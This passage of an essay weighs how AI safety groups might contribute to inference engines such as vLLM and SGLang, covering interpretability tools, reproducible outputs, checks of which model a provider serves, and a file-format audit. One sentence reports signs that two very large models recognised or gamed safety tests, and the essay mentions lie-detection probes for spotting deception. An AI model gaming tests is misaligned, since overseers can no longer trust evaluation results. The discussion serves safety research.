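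The scale of the work makes speed important. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Moonshot model. This would have taken about a year at 100 tokens a second, but takes less than two days at 20,000. Goodfire reached speeds of that order with open inference engines.

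*vLLM-Lens*, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2026, gives researchers this access inside vLLM. vLLM mixes tokens from many requests in each pass, so the tool tracks which tokens belong to which request, and records or changes activations only where a user has asked. In the developers' test on 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model, it was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool. It can also split a model over several machines, and ran three lie-detection probes on a trillion-parameter model in under five minutes. Working at this scale matters because other researchers had found signs that two very large models recognised or gamed safety tests, and did not find them in smaller models.

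The developers ran these comparisons on the cluster they had tuned the tool for, so other users may see a smaller advantage. The tool also gives access to only one part of the model, the running total that each layer adds to. nnsight, an older and more flexible library, was 10.6 times slower in the version they tested, but a newer version matched vLLM-Lens's speed on a single GPU.

nnsight can also run experiments on the shared hardware of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). As *NNsight and NDIF* explains, it records an experiment as a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF's servers, where a large model is already in memory.

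vLLM-Lens is a plug-in, so it leaves the engine's ordinary speed unchanged and gives almost nothing to a company that only wants to serve a chatbot. But other people wanted similar access. IBM's *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) appeared a month earlier and complained of the same gap. vLLM itself has added a way to extract some activations, because developers need them to train the small models that guess tokens ahead, according to vLLM's *Speculative decoding*. The institute may therefore have brought basic access forward by only a few months. Its support for very large models, and its connection to Inspect, the institute's own free toolkit for testing models, probably had a larger counterfactual effect.

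### Reproducible outputs

When the batch size changes, an inference engine adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A language model can therefore give different answers to the same question even when it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even when people run vLLM or SGLang on their own hardware. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers.

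Safety researchers want to repeat the exact computation that led a model to misbehave, and to know that a change in a test score came from the model. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%. An effect that small rarely matters for an average score, but it could hide or create a rare failure.

The usual remedy is to make each kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, published such kernels in September 2025, and SGLang had a working version within weeks. The published slowdowns vary greatly.

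| System | Test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 256 requests to a model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU | 24–55% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs | 59–534% |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | The same | 183–930% |
| Detent | The same | 4–17% |
| BlockLock | Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, four requests at a time | 5–7% |

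The first row comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and the next three from Xin and colleagues, who measured the delay for users of a busy service. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the settings that let batch size affect the result. *BlockLock* (2026) instead holds the batch's shape constant. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, with the usual kernels, a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, so a low-overhead method matters for a public service.

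The reproducibility modes built into engines such as vLLM and SGLang also don't work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared outputs bit by bit. Most of the modes passed every check on Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them failed some checks of every kind on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The researchers also built their own engine, with a mathematical proof of reproducibility, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

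Much of the demand for reproducible outputs comes from people who want to make models more capable. Xin and colleagues report a reinforcement-learning run that collapsed with the standard software but stayed stable with Detent. LMSYS named reproducible reinforcement learning as a goal from the start.

A safety organisation would therefore add little by writing another reproducible engine. At least five groups published one in 2026, and RadixArk, the company behind SGLang, employs one of Detent's authors. Testing the existing modes on the models that safety researchers study, and reporting the failures, would cost less and be less likely to duplicate other work.

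### Checking which model a provider ran

A company that sells access to a model can save money by quietly running a smaller or less precise version. An outside tester may also want to know whether the public is using the model that passed a safety test.

Karvonen and colleagues check this with a shared random seed. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise *g* to each candidate's score *ℓ* and taking the highest total, where *τ* controls how much the noise matters:

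$$z_i = \ell_i + \tau g_i$$

When *τ* is 1, two candidates with scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and noise of 0.3 and 0.5 have totals of 2.3 and 2.4, so an honest provider returns the second. A checker with the same model and seed calculates the same totals, apart from rounding. If the provider returned the first candidate, the checker records a gap of 0.1. One small gap proves nothing, but a provider that has changed the model will produce too many of them.

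Honest providers matched the checker on over 98% of tokens. The method almost perfectly separated honest providers from ones that had cut the model to 4-bit precision, using no more than 300 tokens of output. It requires no extra computing from the provider, and checking an answer is usually several times faster than generating it. The team, which included members from the safety organisations MATS and FAR AI, published a version for vLLM.

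Other methods require the provider to supply a fingerprint of the model's activations. *TOPLOC* (2025) reduces the storage this needs more than a thousandfold. Karvonen and colleagues object that such a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, because a provider could produce the text some other way and then compute a valid fingerprint for it.

Customers of a closed model can't use either approach, since they have neither the weights nor the hidden instructions that come before their prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a cryptographic proof that reveals neither, but producing one took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the model's computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. For now,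 it is more practical for an auditor with access to a closed model's weights and seeds to use the seed method.

Output checks are among the best candidates for a safety organisation's time because they don't make anyone's model more capable and the providers with the most to hide won't pay for them. Customers who suspect they are getting a worse model will pay, so safety groups are not the only possible source of funds.

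### Auditing code that everyone runs

An audit of the Safetensors file format is a good example of a cheap contribution to security. PyTorch used to save models in a format called pickle, which can contain commands as well as numbers, so a file that looked like a model could take over the computer of anyone who opened it. Security experts had known this for years, and PyTorch's documentation warned about it, but many AI researchers did not know.

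Hugging Face wrote Safetensors as a replacement, then joined EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI in commissioning an outside audit. The security firm Trail of Bits spent two weeks of effort on it, according to the firm's page on *SafeTensors* (2023), less than the three weeks for the 2% patch in the example. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run an attacker's code. They found gaps in the specification and in the checks on incoming files, which the developers fixed. The three organisations then moved towards making Safetensors their default format, and in April 2026 it joined the PyTorch Foundation.

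Safetensors also loads models up to about 100 times faster than pickle on a CPU. This hardly matters for capability. If loading took ten minutes of a month-long training run, removing the delay would shorten the run by about 0.02%.

Better security protects careless developers as well as careful ones, which some people may dislike. But the public has an interest in the security of even a careless company, because an attacker who takes over its inference server might steal the model's weights or remove its safeguards. The copied code that spread the ShadowMQ flaw would be a natural subject for the next audit.

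### Influence, staff time and reputation

Organisations that contribute in the hope of steering a project are unlikely to influence its large decisions. The PyTorch Foundation's summary of vLLM's plans for the third quarter of 2026 lists work on agents, faster responses, KV cache storage and reinforcement learning, but nothing specifically for safety. vLLM's sponsors sell chips and computing, and one safety group among hundreds of contributors will not persuade the project to stop making its software faster.

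A few engineers can have real influence on small questions. vLLM-Lens describes vLLM's plug-in system as poorly documented, and the rival version of nnsight worked with only one release of vLLM. Every group that studies models this way would benefit from better documentation and from automatic tests that catch changes that would break safety tools. Companies that only want speed would gain little from this work, so they have little reason to do it.

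The main drawback of contributing is the staff time it takes. Few engineers understand both inference engines and safety research, and working on a library takes them away from experiments. Maintenance also continues after the first release. vLLM publishes a new version every two weeks, according to the PyTorch Foundation, so a plug-in that needed two days' work for each version would take up about a fifth of an engineer's time. An organisation that can't commit to that may do better to support an existing tool.

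Contributions can earn the trust of maintainers and attract good engineers. But a safety organisation that speeds up AI in general can lose credibility when it warns that AI is moving too fast. Conjecture published its policy partly so others could hold it to account. These effects are too hard to measure to justify a contribution that is otherwise a bad idea, but they might settle a close case.

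### A decision rule

1. Use the libraries freely, report bugs, and publish fixes for faults that get in the way of safety work.
2. Before starting anything larger, find out who else is working on it. If somebody else is likely to finish within a few months, test their version instead.
3. Build a feature if safety researchers would do most of the work that depends on it, or if it makes nobody's model more capable. Prefer a plug-in that leaves the engine's general speed alone, and budget for its maintenance.
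4. Pay for security reviews of widely used code when no company has taken responsibility for it.
5. Leave general speedups to the companies that profit from them, unless the benefit to safety exceeds the cost even with a pessimistic estimate of the harm.

By this rule, vLLM-Lens, seed-based output checks and the Safetensors audit were good uses of time, but the original 2% patch would not be.

Reasonable people would still disagree about general speedups to inference. People who fear that a few companies will control AI may welcome anything that makes open-weight models cheaper to run, and would count the savings to universities and small companies as a benefit. Those who expect disaster if AI arrives a few months sooner would consider nearly all the savings harmful.

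Safety-minded organisations might also disagree about contributing to reproducible reinforcement learning, which lets researchers repeat and study a training run that went wrong but also makes training more reliable for everyone. The balance depends on how much safety researchers would learn from repeating runs, and there is little evidence about that so far.

Deciding whether to publish is even harder when the discovery is accidental. If a safety researcher found a way to halve the cost of training, Conjecture's policy would require keeping it secret, though the organisation could still use it for its own experiments. But such a valuable secret might leak, or another company might find the same method and use it alone. People who worry most about how fast AI advances would probably accept those risks, while those who worry most about one company getting far ahead might prefer to publish.
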